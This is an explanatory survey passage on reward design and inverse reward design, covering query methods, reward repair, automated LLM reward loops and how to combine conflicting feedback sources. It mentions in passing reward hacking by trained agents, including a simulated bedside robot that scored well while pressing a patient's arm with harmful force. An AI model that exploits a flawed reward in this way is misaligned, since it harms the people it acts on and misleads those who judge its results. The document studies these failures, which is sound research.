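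Without the second term, the agent would ask Alice to choose between two identical flights, because it can't predict which she will pick. Subtracting that term removes this kind of uncertainty. The question about the $6 and $8 flights gives only 0.30 bits because Alice may well answer it wrongly. At $\beta = 5$, it would give 0.97 bits.

Finding the best menu exactly would take too long, because a pool of 100 rewards allows more than 75 million menus of five. Mindermann and colleagues therefore start each menu with a random reward and repeatedly add the one that raises the gain most, which takes at most about 500 evaluations. Using a small pool loses little, because many rewards lead to the same behaviour. The agent stores its plans for the pool in advance, so it doesn't need to plan while the designer is answering.

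### Letting the designer set a few weights

It can be hard for the designer to choose from a menu of rewards if they lead to behaviours that differ in many ways. *Active Inverse Reward Design* therefore also proposes the *feature query*, in which the agent fixes most of the reward's weights and the designer sets the rest, for instance with sliders, while she watches how the behaviour changes. She can choose any reward that has the fixed weights.

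What Alice's answer reveals depends on which weights the agent fixes. Suppose she can set the overnight penalty while the price weight stays at −1. If the agent fixes the stop weight at −5, any penalty below 6 leads to the $7 flight and any penalty above 6 leads to the $8 flight. She leaves it below 6, but the agent already knew from her original proxy that she preferred the $7 flight. If the agent fixes the stop weight at 0, penalties below 2 lead to the $6 flight and penalties above 2 lead to the $8 flight. She now sets the penalty above 2, which tells the agent something new. The agent uses 0 to exclude the nonstop $7 flight from the choice, not to estimate how much she minds stops.

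The agent estimates the gain from a feature query by trying only a few settings of each free weight, nine if one weight is free and three each (27 combinations) if three are free. It chooses the free features greedily and tunes the fixed weights by gradient descent, starting from the best weights found in a small random search. Even the slowest version took only a few seconds per question on one graphics processor.

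Since Alice judges all these rewards by the behaviour they produce, the agent could also show her only the behaviours. Mindermann and colleagues argue that searching over rewards is usually easier than searching the much larger space of possible behaviours. They also argue that a behaviour that is optimal for some reward should be easier to understand than a random one. Both arguments are plausible, but they test neither on people.

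### Active IRD in simulation

The researchers used two simple tasks with 20 features each. In one, the agent chooses among 100 flights with randomly generated features. In the other, *Chilly World*, it moves around a ten-by-ten grid with walls and 20 objects, and should approach the "hot" objects and avoid the "cold" ones. The features are its distances to the objects. The agent asked 20 questions about a single training environment, then planned with its posterior mean in 100 new ones. In most of the experiments, it considered a million possible intended rewards.

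The first experiment compared randomly chosen menus with full IRD, in which the designer picks from every available reward each time. Full IRD did better on the first question, but after as few as five questions, the agent had lower regret in the new environments with small random menus. By then, it had mostly found the best training behaviour, so it could learn little else from another choice from the full set.

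Choosing menus for their information gain worked much better than choosing them at random, and the advantage grew over time because random questions rarely reduced the little uncertainty that remained. The greedy method also did as well as a search through 10,000 random menus, which took far longer. For feature queries, choosing which weight to free gave good results by itself, and tuning the fixed weights improved the results further. Larger menus reduced the total regret over the 20 questions, assuming people answer long menus as accurately as short ones.

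In all of these experiments, a program simulated the designer. It answered with exactly the probabilities the agent assumed, at the same $\beta$ of 0.5, and in the standard experiments its intended reward was always among the agent's candidates. The results therefore show that the questions are informative if the agent's model of the designer is right.

In a further experiment, the intended reward was *quadratic*, meaning that it included products of features, so that Alice might mind a stop much more on an overnight flight. The agent still asked only about linear rewards, since IRD lets the intended reward take a different form from the proxies. With quadratic rewards in its hypothesis space, the agent learned to behave well in new environments from feature queries about a single weight. It did better with these than with random queries or repeated full IRD. A designer could therefore answer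 simple questions while the agent learns a more complicated reward.

When the agent wrongly assumed that the intended reward was linear, its posterior narrowed around the wrong rewards and its regret stayed high. An agent that stopped asking questions once its posterior was narrow would have stopped too soon, though more questions of the same kind would not necessarily have helped.

### Choosing the environment instead

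He and Dragan let the agent choose environments instead of menus. The designer writes a reward each time, and the agent decides which environment she should look at next. For example, the agent might show Alice a list with no nonstop flights left. She would see it buy the $6 overnight ticket, realise what she had forgotten and revise her reward.

They describe the whole design process as a decision problem for the agent. Its state consists of the environments the designer has considered so far and the intended reward, which the agent can't observe. An action adds an environment, and the designer responds with a new proxy. The agent should choose a set of environments $S$ that will leave it with a belief $b_S$ that works well after deployment:

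$$\max_{S}\ \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top} \phi(\xi_{w,M})\right], \qquad w \sim b_S$$

The bracketed term is the intended reward earned by a plan $\xi_{w,M}$ that is optimal in environment $M$ for weights $w$ drawn from that belief. The average is over both $w$ and the deployment environments $M$. The agent can't compute this, because it knows neither the intended weights $w^*$ nor the environments it will meet after deployment. Instead, it looks one question ahead and picks the environment that it expects will most reduce its uncertainty about the weights. This is information gain again, measured as the reduction in uncertainty about the reward instead of about the answer.

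The agent represents its posterior with a *particle filter*, a collection of candidate weight vectors. After each new proxy, it scores every candidate by how well it explains the proxy and then resamples, which duplicates good candidates and tends to remove poor ones. To choose the next environment, the agent draws 64 environments at random and plans in each one for 500 candidates. Solving these 32,000 planning problems in batches took about four minutes. He and Dragan also saved time by assuming that the designer's next proxy would match her intended reward exactly.

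In their driving task, a car has to merge into the leftmost of three lanes while avoiding two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward weighs six features, such as speed, control effort and closeness to other cars. The agent could choose from about 274,000 development environments. The researchers tested it on a different set, in which the other cars started within a narrower range around the agent's car. They compared its choices with random ones and with the environments that looked hardest because the cars and cones were closest.

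With simulated designers, the agent's choices led to lower regret than either alternative, both when the designer revised one reward for all the environments and when she wrote a separate one for each. The most useful environments often didn't look difficult. One was a fairly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash. This simulation was a harder test than the one for active IRD, because the inference assumed that the designer's reliability, $\beta$, was at least ten times its simulated value.

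### Failures the checks missed

Fourteen robotics experts from He and Dragan's institution wrote rewards for the driving they preferred. Each had ten minutes to get used to the features, then did four rounds of design with each method. Since nobody knew the experts' intended rewards, the researchers counted violations of seven rules covering things like collisions, speeding, harsh control and leaving the road. Rewards written for environments the agent chose led to the fewest violations on average. The experts also watched their current rewards at work in newly proposed environments, and rated the behaviour worse in those the agent chose than in those that looked hardest.

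Developers often search for bad cases by looking for broken rules, but that would have missed some of the environments in which the experts liked the driving least. The car broke none of the seven rules in these environments, though in several it only narrowly avoided a collision. Tailgating broke no rule either. A person watching the car can object to faults that nobody thought to forbid. Because the rules miss these subtler faults, the violation counts don't measure how much the method reduced them.

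### What each kind of question can reveal

With Active IRD, the agent can ask about any behaviour that some reward would produce in the training environment, including behaviour no sensible designer would choose. It can therefore find out that Alice dislikes overnight flights without a new list of flights, provided her current list includes some overnight ones. If it doesn't, the agent can use Assisted Reward Design to look for a list that does among its development environments. The proxy Alice writes for that list will again mostly reveal the best choice on it, so the agent may need several lists to learn how she ranks the rest.

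Liampas combines the two approaches. The agent groups the environments it encounters in use into batches, picks one menu for each batch, and asks the designer to answer it separately for each environment. A single answer for the whole batch would be ambiguous, because the same reward can do well in one environment and badly in another. The agent carries its posterior over to the next batch, so it can begin to learn about a new kind of terrain after encountering it. However, it has to deal with that terrain once before it can ask, so Liampas adds cautious planning.

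Like ordinary IRD, these methods cannot learn the weight of a feature that appears in no available environment. He and Dragan acknowledge that their method works best when the development environments cover everything the agent will meet later.

In a different case, Alice's simulator contains lava but the agent has no feature for it. Alice can then see the robot drive into the lava, and she can add a feature for it. The agent measures that feature in all the earlier environments and recomputes its posterior from every proxy she has written so far. Questions about a menu of weights would not have shown her that anything was missing, unless she happened to notice it in the robot's behaviour.

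### Asking about outcomes that never happened

The agent can also learn about situations missing from the available environments by asking about hypothetical outcomes. For example, it could ask Alice whether she would rather cross one cell of lava or twenty cells of dirt, even if none of her maps has any lava.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, build a method on such "would you rather" questions. Each answer rules out all the weights that disagree with it, and they choose the next question so that it cuts the remaining region through its centre. For one trade-off, this is repeated halving. If Alice's dislike of overnight flights is worth between $0 and $16, four answers narrow it to a range of $1. For $n$ weights, the number of questions grows roughly as $n \log(nR/\epsilon)$, where $R$ is the size of the starting region and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable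 error.

This guarantee depends on reliable answers. A single careless answer can rule out the weights Alice intended, whereas in active IRD it would only make them less probable. The questions can also cover only features on the list, so someone has to think of including lava first. Shi and Knox try to find missing features by having the designer list her objectives and ask why each one matters. "Avoid tolls", for example, leads to "minimise cost". This might turn up something she had forgotten, but it still relies on her memory and imagination.

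EARS, the method in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026), uses language models to list the features. One model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator, and together they draft features and a plausible range for each. The program then generates pairs of outcomes within those ranges and asks which is better. For a pandemic policy, it might compare a long, strict lockdown with few critical cases to looser rules with more cases. The two outcomes differ in at most two features, to make them easier to compare.

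The researchers measured how closely each reward's ranking of real outcomes matched that of a known intended reward, with 1 meaning a perfect match. In one insulin-dosing test, a reward that a language model wrote directly from a realistic description of the goals scored 0.27. When a language model with the same description answered EARS's comparisons instead, the resulting reward scored 0.85. Direct writing scored only 0.21 when the model was given a far more detailed description. EARS usually did better than direct writing, especially where direct writing had done badly, but it did worse in one of the traffic tests.

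These results suggest that it is easier, at least for a language model, to apply a description to particular cases than to turn it into a formula. They are weaker evidence about people. In the tests where the known reward supplied the answers, EARS used 1,000 comparisons without noise or 2,000 with it, far more than most designers would be willing to answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also leave open whether people can make sense of invented outcomes that may be physically impossible.

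### Telling the designer what to look at

Even when a feature is present and varies, the designer may overlook it. If Alice had overlooked grass on her training maps, IRD would treat its missing penalty as evidence that she doesn't mind grass. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) address this problem for robots that learn from demonstrations. An earlier method of theirs identifies features that the demonstrations probably taught badly. In the new paper, the robot discards its beliefs about those features and keeps its beliefs about the well-taught ones. It assumes that irrelevant features have weights close to zero. Questions with a high information gain then automatically concern the neglected features, and the robot can tell the person which ones it is unsure about.

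In simulated tests with a robot arm, correcting the robot's beliefs in this way improved the learned reward by an average of 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten, compared with ordinary active learning. In a study with 12 people, both the corrected beliefs and the explanations improved the results, and each helped more when combined with the other. But the researchers gave the robot the right list of neglected features, so they didn't test what happens when the list is wrong.

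Participants found the explained questions easier but didn't significantly prefer them overall. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. The simulations suggest the same difficulty. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, explained questions helped at first, but the learned reward later got worse. Someone who compares two options only on the named feature reveals whether she cares about it but not how much she would give up for it. If the agent asked Alice to consider only whether a flight was overnight, it would learn that she prefers to fly by day, but not that she would pay $3 to do so.

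### Repairing a reward after it fails

IRD assumes that the designer's proxy works reasonably well in training, which was not true of the CoastRunners boat. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, drop this assumption. The designer supplies a proxy and a reference policy, such as one already in use. People then compare the behaviour the proxy produces with the reference behaviour, and the method learns a correction $g$ that it adds to the proxy:

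$$\hat r(s, a, s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s')$$

Here $s$, $a$ and $s'$ are a state, an action and the state that follows. Where the proxy already agrees with people's preferences, the method is designed to leave it unchanged. Where it disagrees, the method favours lowering the reward for the worse behaviour over raising it for the better one, because faulty proxies usually set rewards too high. For example, cars rewarded for high average speed might block a motorway on-ramp to keep traffic moving. The correction would reduce the reward for blocking the ramp and leave most other rewards unchanged. After each correction, the agent trains again and people make new comparisons.

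The method needed substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch on a set of tasks known for reward hacking. The preferences came from a simulation, and the agent still has to misbehave, at least in a simulator, before anyone can correct it. Active IRD is meant to find the ambiguity before that happens.

Much recent work automates the revisions with language models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which a model writes several reward functions as code, the system trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best one after seeing the results. The first draft matters less because the system can discard drafts that fail. In one run on a button-pressing task, the agent trained on the best of eight drafts succeeded 89 percent of the time, while the agent trained on the worst never succeeded.

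The questions in these loops mostly go to the language model. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) gives the model the success rate and a diagnosis of what went wrong, and its revisions raised success on one puzzle from 29 to 99 percent. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025), a language model and a human expert each revised a game agent's reward weights over five rounds with the same information, and the human made more drastic changes. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) also allows human feedback in the loop. A success rate can show that a reward trains the agent badly, but only a person can say that the task description left out something she wanted.

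The designer also has to be able to see the problem. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos of trained robots and judged whether they had completed their tasks. Their ratings correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark's scores on simple manipulation tasks, but at only 0.36 on tasks that involve helping a patient and 0.26 on tasks for a humanoid robot. Two raters are too few for precise figures, but the low correlations make sense because force is hard to judge from a video. One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

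Active IRD and Assisted Reward Design both rely on the designer to recognise bad behaviour when she sees it. That is reasonable when Alice compares ticket prices and departure times. To judge the bedside robot, she would need to see the force measurements along with the video, or her answer could teach the agent that pressing so hard was fine.

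## What should the agent believe when two reward functions conflict?

Besides writing proxy rewards and answering the agent's questions, Alice might show what she wants by demonstrating a route, pushing the robot away from a bad one, or switching it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each of these as a choice from a set of options, and assume that people are more likely to choose options that lead to more of the intended reward. An agent can then combine evidence of any kind by multiplying likelihoods, just as it can with proxies written for separate environments. But if its model of one source is wrong, multiplying can make it confident of something absurd.

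### One model for many kinds of feedback

To fit a kind of feedback into the scheme, a researcher has to specify the options the person chose from and the robot behaviour that each option stands for, which Jeon and colleagues call its *grounding*. Let $\mathcal C$ be the set of options, and let $\phi_c$ hold the expected feature totals of the behaviour that option $c$ stands for. With linear rewards, the probability that someone whose intended reward has weights $w$ chooses $c$ is

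$$P(c \mid w) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \phi_c\right)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal C} \exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \phi_{c'}\right)}$$

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | the two paths on offer | that path |
| Demonstration | every path the person could have shown | that path |
| Correction | every push she could have given the robot | the robot's path, smoothly bent to fit the push |
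| Off switch | press it or leave it alone | stopping on the spot, or carrying on |
| Proxy reward | every proxy she could have written | what the robot does with that proxy in training |

The last row is IRD's observation model. The options are often implicit, since nobody gives Alice a list of all the routes she could demonstrate, and people may not be trying to communicate. For example, if a carpet lies on one route to a goal and is still spotless, people have probably been walking around it, and a robot can take this as a sign that it should too.

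Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by supposing that people settle for options somewhat worse than the best. The exponential form has the highest entropy of all choice distributions with the same average shortfall, so using it requires the fewest assumptions about how people choose. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller $\beta$.

One kind of feedback can resolve what another leaves uncertain. Alice's proxy left her robot with even odds that she minds lava. Suppose the robot now starts across some lava. Finishing the route is worth 5 points if she doesn't mind lava and −5 if she does, while stopping is worth 0. At $\beta = 1$, she would press the off switch 0.7 percent of the time if she doesn't mind lava and 99.3 percent of the time if she does. If she presses it, the robot's probability that she minds lava rises from 0.5 to 0.99. The robot can update on further signals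 of any kind by multiplying in their likelihoods, each calculated with its own set of options and its own $\beta$.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the combination with a robot arm whose reward has three weights, for efficiency, distance from a person and distance from a table. They started with 1,371 possible weightings and treated every choice as perfectly reliable, so each choice ruled out the weightings inconsistent with it. A proxy that worked in two training environments left many weightings that produced very different behavior in two test environments. An improved version of one path, followed by a comparison of two others, left only weightings that gave the right path in all four environments.

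In their gridworld simulations, demonstrations were the best feedback to ask for at first, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. The later advantage of comparisons is consistent with a proof in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) that comparisons can ultimately leave less ambiguity about the reward. A comparison can pair any two paths, while a demonstration or a correction is informative only about paths with the same starting state. New kinds of feedback should also fit the scheme, such as the one in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), where an expert looks at two sets of demonstrations by other agents and states which she prefers.

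As with separate proxies, multiplying assumes that the signals are independent given the intended reward. That assumption fails when Alice can choose how to give feedback. If she could have nudged the robot but switched it off instead, she probably saw no nudge that would have helped. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who could either correct a robot near lava or turn it off. A robot that considered the option the person had not chosen learned more and lost less reward. But when the simulated person picked the type of feedback at random, a robot that assumed the choice was deliberate did badly. The researchers warn that a robot with a wrong model of people could infer a worse reward than a designer would write by hand.

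### Cake or toast

In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) ask what an agent should do when reward functions learned from two sources conflict. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast, but she almost always eats cake. A system that learns from her words infers with high confidence that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her actions infers with equal confidence that she prefers cake. Perhaps she praised toast to impress her friends, or perhaps she wants to eat healthily and gives in at weak moments. At least one system has modelled her wrongly, but the agent can't tell which.

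Another of their examples shows how multiplication fails here. An assistant can book Alice one of four flights:

- $1 and 9 hours
- $2 and 5 hours
- $6 and 2 hours
- $9 and 1 hour

Alice said she wants the shortest flight, which the assistant represents as weights of (−1, −9) on dollars and hours. Her past bookings were mostly cheap, which suggests weights of (−9, −1). The first reward makes the $9 flight best, and the second makes the $1 flight best. Suppose the assistant treats both rewards as proxies under IRD's observation model, with $\beta = 1$ and one possible proxy for each flight.

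| Candidate weights (dollars, hours) | Likelihood of the stated reward | Likelihood of the reward from past bookings | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −9) | 0.998 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| (−9, −1) | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.993 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| (−5, −5) | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| (+1, +1) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

If the assistant considers only the first three candidates and starts with equal priors, it becomes practically certain that Alice weighs dollars and hours equally and books the $2 flight. Yet under that reward, each signal had a likelihood of about 3 in 10 million. The posterior doesn't reflect this, because normalising only compares the candidates with each other. Assuming less reliable sources hardly helps, since the equal-weight reward (−5, −5) still has a probability of 0.90 at $\beta = 0.1$.

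With the fourth candidate included, the assistant becomes almost certain that Alice likes expensive, long flights. That reward best explains why someone would want the $9 flight and the $1 flight but neither of the two in between. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect nonsensical results like this whenever rewards conflict because of a bad model. They doubt that anyone can build a perfect model of human biases, but a better one would reduce the problem.

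### What should the combined distribution contain?

Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the agent to fall back on a broader distribution over rewards. How broad the distribution should be depends on what it is used for. They assume that the agent can learn more about Alice later but has to act in the meantime, so it should earn what reward it can while keeping its options open. They derive four desiderata from this assumption.

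Suppose each feature's weight has a small chance of being wrong in each input reward, independently of the other input. Where the inputs differ, one of the two weights is probably right. The agent's distribution over rewards should therefore include every reward that takes each weight from one input or the other. In the flights example, these *mixed-weight rewards* are the two inputs themselves, plus (−1, −1) and (−9, −9).

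The two new rewards both make the $2 flight best, as does the average of the inputs, (−5, −5). None of the mixed-weight rewards makes the $6 flight best, although (−3, −7), which lies between the inputs, does. So Krasheninnikov and colleagues also want the distribution to cover all the intermediate trade-offs between features. The assistant can then ask Alice whether the $6 flight would suit her instead of ruling it out.

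The distribution should also be informative, meaning that if both inputs lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the distribution should too. The weak version of this requirement applies only when all the mixed-weight rewards lead to the same behaviour, and the medium version applies when the two inputs do. The strong version applies to each feature separately. Suppose the $1 and $9 flights leave from the city airport and the other two from a distant one, and neither input gives any weight to the airport. Both inputs lead to the city airport, so the strong version requires every reward in the distribution to lead there too. Averaging the weights violates this requirement because it leads to the $2 flight, which leaves from the distant airport.

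Finally, the distribution should give about equal probability to the behaviours that the two input reward functions lead to. Otherwise, an agent trying to keep both options open may give one up because the other reward function happens to use larger numbers.

Informativeness conflicts with including the mixed-weight rewards. For example, suppose an agent in a kitchen can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but can't reverse any of these steps. One input gives 3 points for cake and 1 for pasta, and the other gives 3 for toast and 1 for pasta. Combining the first input's zero for toast with the second's zero for cake produces a mixed-weight reward that values only pasta, so the agent should save its flour. But neither input would lead it to make pasta, so by the strong version of informativeness it should make dough, which uses up the flour. Making dough is sensible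 if agreement between the sources is good evidence, but a mistake if both have undervalued pasta.

### Multitask inverse reward design

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' own method, *multitask inverse reward design* (MIRD), mixes the behaviour that the inputs produce instead of their weights. It borrows IRD's assumption that each input reward works well in the training environment, but allows the two to have been written for different tasks. To draw one reward from its distribution, MIRD takes three steps:

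1. Draw a random number $b$ between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of paths in the training environment. Each path comes from optimising $\tilde w_1$ with probability $b$, and from optimising $\tilde w_2$ otherwise.
3. Run maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning on the whole set, to find a single reward $w$ that explains it as if one person had demonstrated all the paths.

Repeating these steps with new values of $b$ builds up the distribution. The third step looks for a reward whose noisy optimiser produces the same average feature totals as the simulated paths. Since those paths are a mixture of two behaviours, every reward $w$ in the distribution satisfies

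$$\phi_w = \alpha\, \tilde\phi_1 + (1 - \alpha)\, \tilde\phi_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Here $\tilde\phi_1$ and $\tilde\phi_2$ are the feature expectations of the inputs. This is the paper's Theorem 1. It implies the strong version of informativeness, because if the inputs have the same total for a feature, so does any mixture of them. Behaviour is also balanced if $b$ is as likely to favour one input as the other.

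Theorem 2 limits how badly the agent can do. If it optimises any reward from the distribution, its lowest possible return under the intended reward $w^*$ is

$$\min_w\ w^{*\top} \phi_w = \min\left(w^{*\top} \tilde\phi_1,\ w^{*\top} \tilde\phi_2\right)$$

The return from a mixture is a weighted average of the two inputs' returns, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two. Following a sampled reward is therefore never worse than following the worse input, though it can still be bad if both inputs are. The theorem applies only in the training environment, and only to an agent that follows a single sampled reward, not to one that averages the samples and plans with the average.

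Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't run MIRD on the flights, but a calculation by hand shows a weakness. Suppose half the simulated bookings are for the $9 flight and half for the $1 flight. The weights inferred in the third step must then make these two flights about equally attractive and much better than the $2 and $6 flights. The only linear rewards that do this have positive weights on both dollars and hours, about +2.3 each if the simulated agent has a rationality parameter of 1. This is the absurd reward that won under multiplication. It is harmless on the original list, where it leads to one of the flights ranked highest by an input reward, but on a new list it would favour flights that are both expensive and slow. Krasheninnikov and colleagues do say that for use in a new environment the distribution must contain the intended reward itself, not just a reward that produces the same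 behaviour in training.

Their variant *MIRD-IF* ("independent features") changes the second step so that each simulated path can come from any mixed-weight reward. Some of the assistant's simulated bookings would now be for the $2 flight. If half the bookings are for the $2 flight and half for the $9 flight, the third step gives weights of about −0.2 on dollars and −0.4 on hours, which make the $6 flight best. MIRD-IF covers the trade-offs that MIRD leaves out, but it is informative only in the weak sense. It could also become unwieldy, because every disputed feature doubles the number of mixed-weight rewards, and twenty disputed features would give more than a million.

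### Simpler methods

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare the two algorithms with five methods that work directly on the weights:

| Method | Distribution over rewards | Informative | Includes mixed-weight rewards | Covers intermediate trade-offs | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | only a weighted sum of the inputs | medium | no | no | no |
| Gaussian | a bell curve around their average | no | yes | yes | no |
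| Input mixtures | all weighted averages of the inputs | medium | no | no | roughly |
| Mixed-weight mixtures | all weighted averages of the mixed-weight rewards | weak | yes | yes | roughly |
| Uniform points | the mixed-weight rewards, all equally likely | weak | yes | no | yes |
| MIRD | rewards that explain mixtures of the inputs' behaviour | strong | no | no | yes |
| MIRD-IF | rewards that explain mixtures of the mixed-weight rewards' behaviour | weak | yes | yes | yes |

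MIRD is the only method that is informative in the strong sense, and MIRD-IF meets all the desiderata if the weak version is enough.

A "yes" in the table can mean very little. The Gaussian method formally includes every reward because it gives each one some probability. But in the paper's experiments, the bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.71 for each weight, whatever the inputs are. In the flight example, it would be centred on (−5, −5), with about a 92 percent chance of a reward that favours the $2 flight and an 8 percent chance of one that favours the $6 flight. There would be almost no chance of a reward that favours either of the two flights Alice's words and actions pointed to.

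The "no" for input mixtures can mislead in the other direction. On the flight list, averages of the two inputs, which include (−3, −7), can make any of the four flights best. The method has problems when there are more features, because a single mixing proportion then has to set all the trade-offs.

### Tests in a toy kitchen

The experiments use the kitchen described above, laid out as a gridworld. The agent plans with *attainable utility preservation*, a method that discourages actions which would make other rewards harder to achieve later. Krasheninnikov and colleagues adapted it so that the agent chooses the action

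$$\arg\max_a \left( Q(s, a) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_w\left[\max\left(Q_w(s, \varnothing) - Q_w(s, a),\ 0\right)\right] \right)$$

$Q(s, a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $Q_w$ is the same quantity under a reward $w$ drawn from the distribution. The action $\varnothing$ is doing nothing. The penalty measures how much the agent would lose, on average over the possible rewards, by acting instead of doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. Because the penalty affects only the choice of the next action, the agent can start on a plan and stop just before the step that would make an option unavailable.

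The researchers checked each result over five random seeds. With the two inputs that value cake or toast at 3 and pasta at 1, the methods behaved as the desiderata predict. MIRD and input mixtures made dough, while MIRD-IF and the other three methods that include mixed-weight rewards saved the flour. The additive method made cake or toast because it has only one reward and so no options to protect.

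In another test, both reward functions favoured cake. The one written by hand gave it a weight of 1. The other came from an algorithm that, as with the clean carpet, infers what people want from the state they have left things in. There was already a cake in the kitchen, so it inferred a weight of about 0.1. Every method except the Gaussian one made another cake. The Gaussian method's distribution for the cake weight had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which leaves a 22 percent chance that Alice dislikes cake, so the agent avoided making one.

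In the balance test, one input reward function gave toast 1 point and the other gave cake between 0.01 and 0.7 points, with $\lambda$ ranging from 0.01 to 5. The agent should make dough and then wait, because it doesn't know which the person wants. The additive method always made toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to choose toast just because its reward was larger, and MIRD was the more robust of the two. MIRD-IF starts with a slight bias towards toast because, of the four mixed-weight rewards, two favour toast, one favours cake and one gives no points for either.

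However, both methods sometimes left the agent doing nothing. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trace this to the inverse reinforcement learning step. If all the simulated paths in a set end in toast, the algorithm may infer a positive weight on toast and negative weights on cake and dough, although neither input reward penalises dough. The agent then avoids making dough in case Alice objects to it. As with the flights, the inferred reward fits the behaviour but weights features that nobody mentioned.

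All of this evidence comes from one small kitchen environment with known dynamics, linear rewards and no human participants. The researchers didn't test active learning, where the agent would ask Alice which reward is right, even though it is one of the two main uses they have in mind and the main reason for covering intermediate trade-offs. They also didn't test realistic environments, where the agent may not know how its actions affect the world and can't list every state. MIRD would need a lot of computation there because it runs inverse reinforcement learning again for each reward it samples. They suggest that the much simpler uniform-points method also works well if the agent only needs to keep its options open.

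### Combining feedback in larger simulations

More recent work has focused on combining different kinds of feedback at a larger scale. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, and trained a separate neural network to predict reward from each. They then averaged the six predictions, either equally or with more weight on the more certain networks, which is close to the additive method. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the combination matched the best single kind of feedback. For a two-legged walker, it did no better than the average of the single kinds, and sometimes worse.

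*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) returns to multiplying likelihoods. It learns one distribution over rewards from preferences, demonstrations, ratings and stop signals together, using neural networks to approximate the posterior. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is roughly the best possible, it scored 100 on a gridworld with a cliff, compared with 54.9 for averaging separately learned rewards. Some of this advantage comes from having more feedback in total. When the researchers held that total fixed, a single informative kind of feedback often beat a mixture on the gridworlds, but mixtures matched or beat the best single kind on the continuous control tasks.

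Baur and colleagues also tested what happens when the model of one source is wrong, for example when it understates the noise in people's preferences. An agent using all four kinds of feedback kept at least 90 percent of its score when the model of preferences, ratings or stop signals was wrong. So multiplication can still work with one wrong model if the other sources outweigh it. But when the model of demonstrations was wrong, the score fell from 100 to 38.1 on the cliff map and to 50 on another, about as low as when all four models were wrong.

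Each of these gridworlds had only one demonstration, compared with 64 preferences, 64 ratings and 256 stop signals. The demonstration probably counted for so much because the model treats each step as a separate choice among actions, so a single path contributes many likelihoods. The errors were also random noise in simulated feedback, whereas Alice's praise of toast would err in the same direction however often the agent asked her. Baur and colleagues note that the noise settings could be inferred along with the reward, which might let an agent trust a source less when the others contradict it, but in these tests the model kept its wrong settings throughout.

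## Does the assumed designer resemble the people who write rewards?

An agent that misjudges how people give feedback, including how they write proxy rewards, can learn the wrong reward. Everything an IRD agent concludes about Alice depends on a model of how she writes rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their model as relatively simple. It treats a designer's errors as independent, and they left systematic errors and studies of human designers to future work.

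The model takes six things for granted:

| The agent assumes that | If this is false, it may |
|---|---|
| it knows the training environment | trust weights that nobody tested |
| it knows which proxies the designer could have written | think she rejected proxies she never considered |
| her errors are independent | take a repeated mistake for confirmation |
| it knows how reliable she is ($\beta$) | be far too sure of its conclusions |
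| she expects it to optimise the proxy as written | misread what she left out |
| her intention is the right goal | serve her at other people's expense |

### Thirty experts and a thirsty animal

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students. The participants worked in a version of Singh and colleagues' grid world, where a simulated animal can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Each had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The aim was to keep the animal free of hunger for as many steps as possible, wherever the food and water were. These were always in two of the corners, but their positions changed each time a participant trained a new agent.

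When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 final rewards were valid, meaning that the best policy under them also got the best score. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 were valid. The first 12 participants struggled on a six-by-six grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a four-by-four grid. Even then, only 10 of those 18 participants' rewards were valid in the hardest layouts.

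One participant's reward gave the animal 0.5 points for each step on which it was hungry but not thirsty. The animal still scored higher by going to eat when the food was nearby, but when the food was in the opposite corner, it scored higher by staying at the water. Booth and colleagues see such cases as support for IRD, because the reward works in some environments and fails in others.

Whether an IRD agent gets this case right depends on which training environment it assumes. If it assumes that the participant was thinking of adjacent corners, it will infer the right behaviour there and remain unsure about other layouts. But the instructions covered all twelve layouts. An agent that treats all twelve as the training environment will infer that, in the hardest ones, the participant wants the animal to stay at the water and go hungry.

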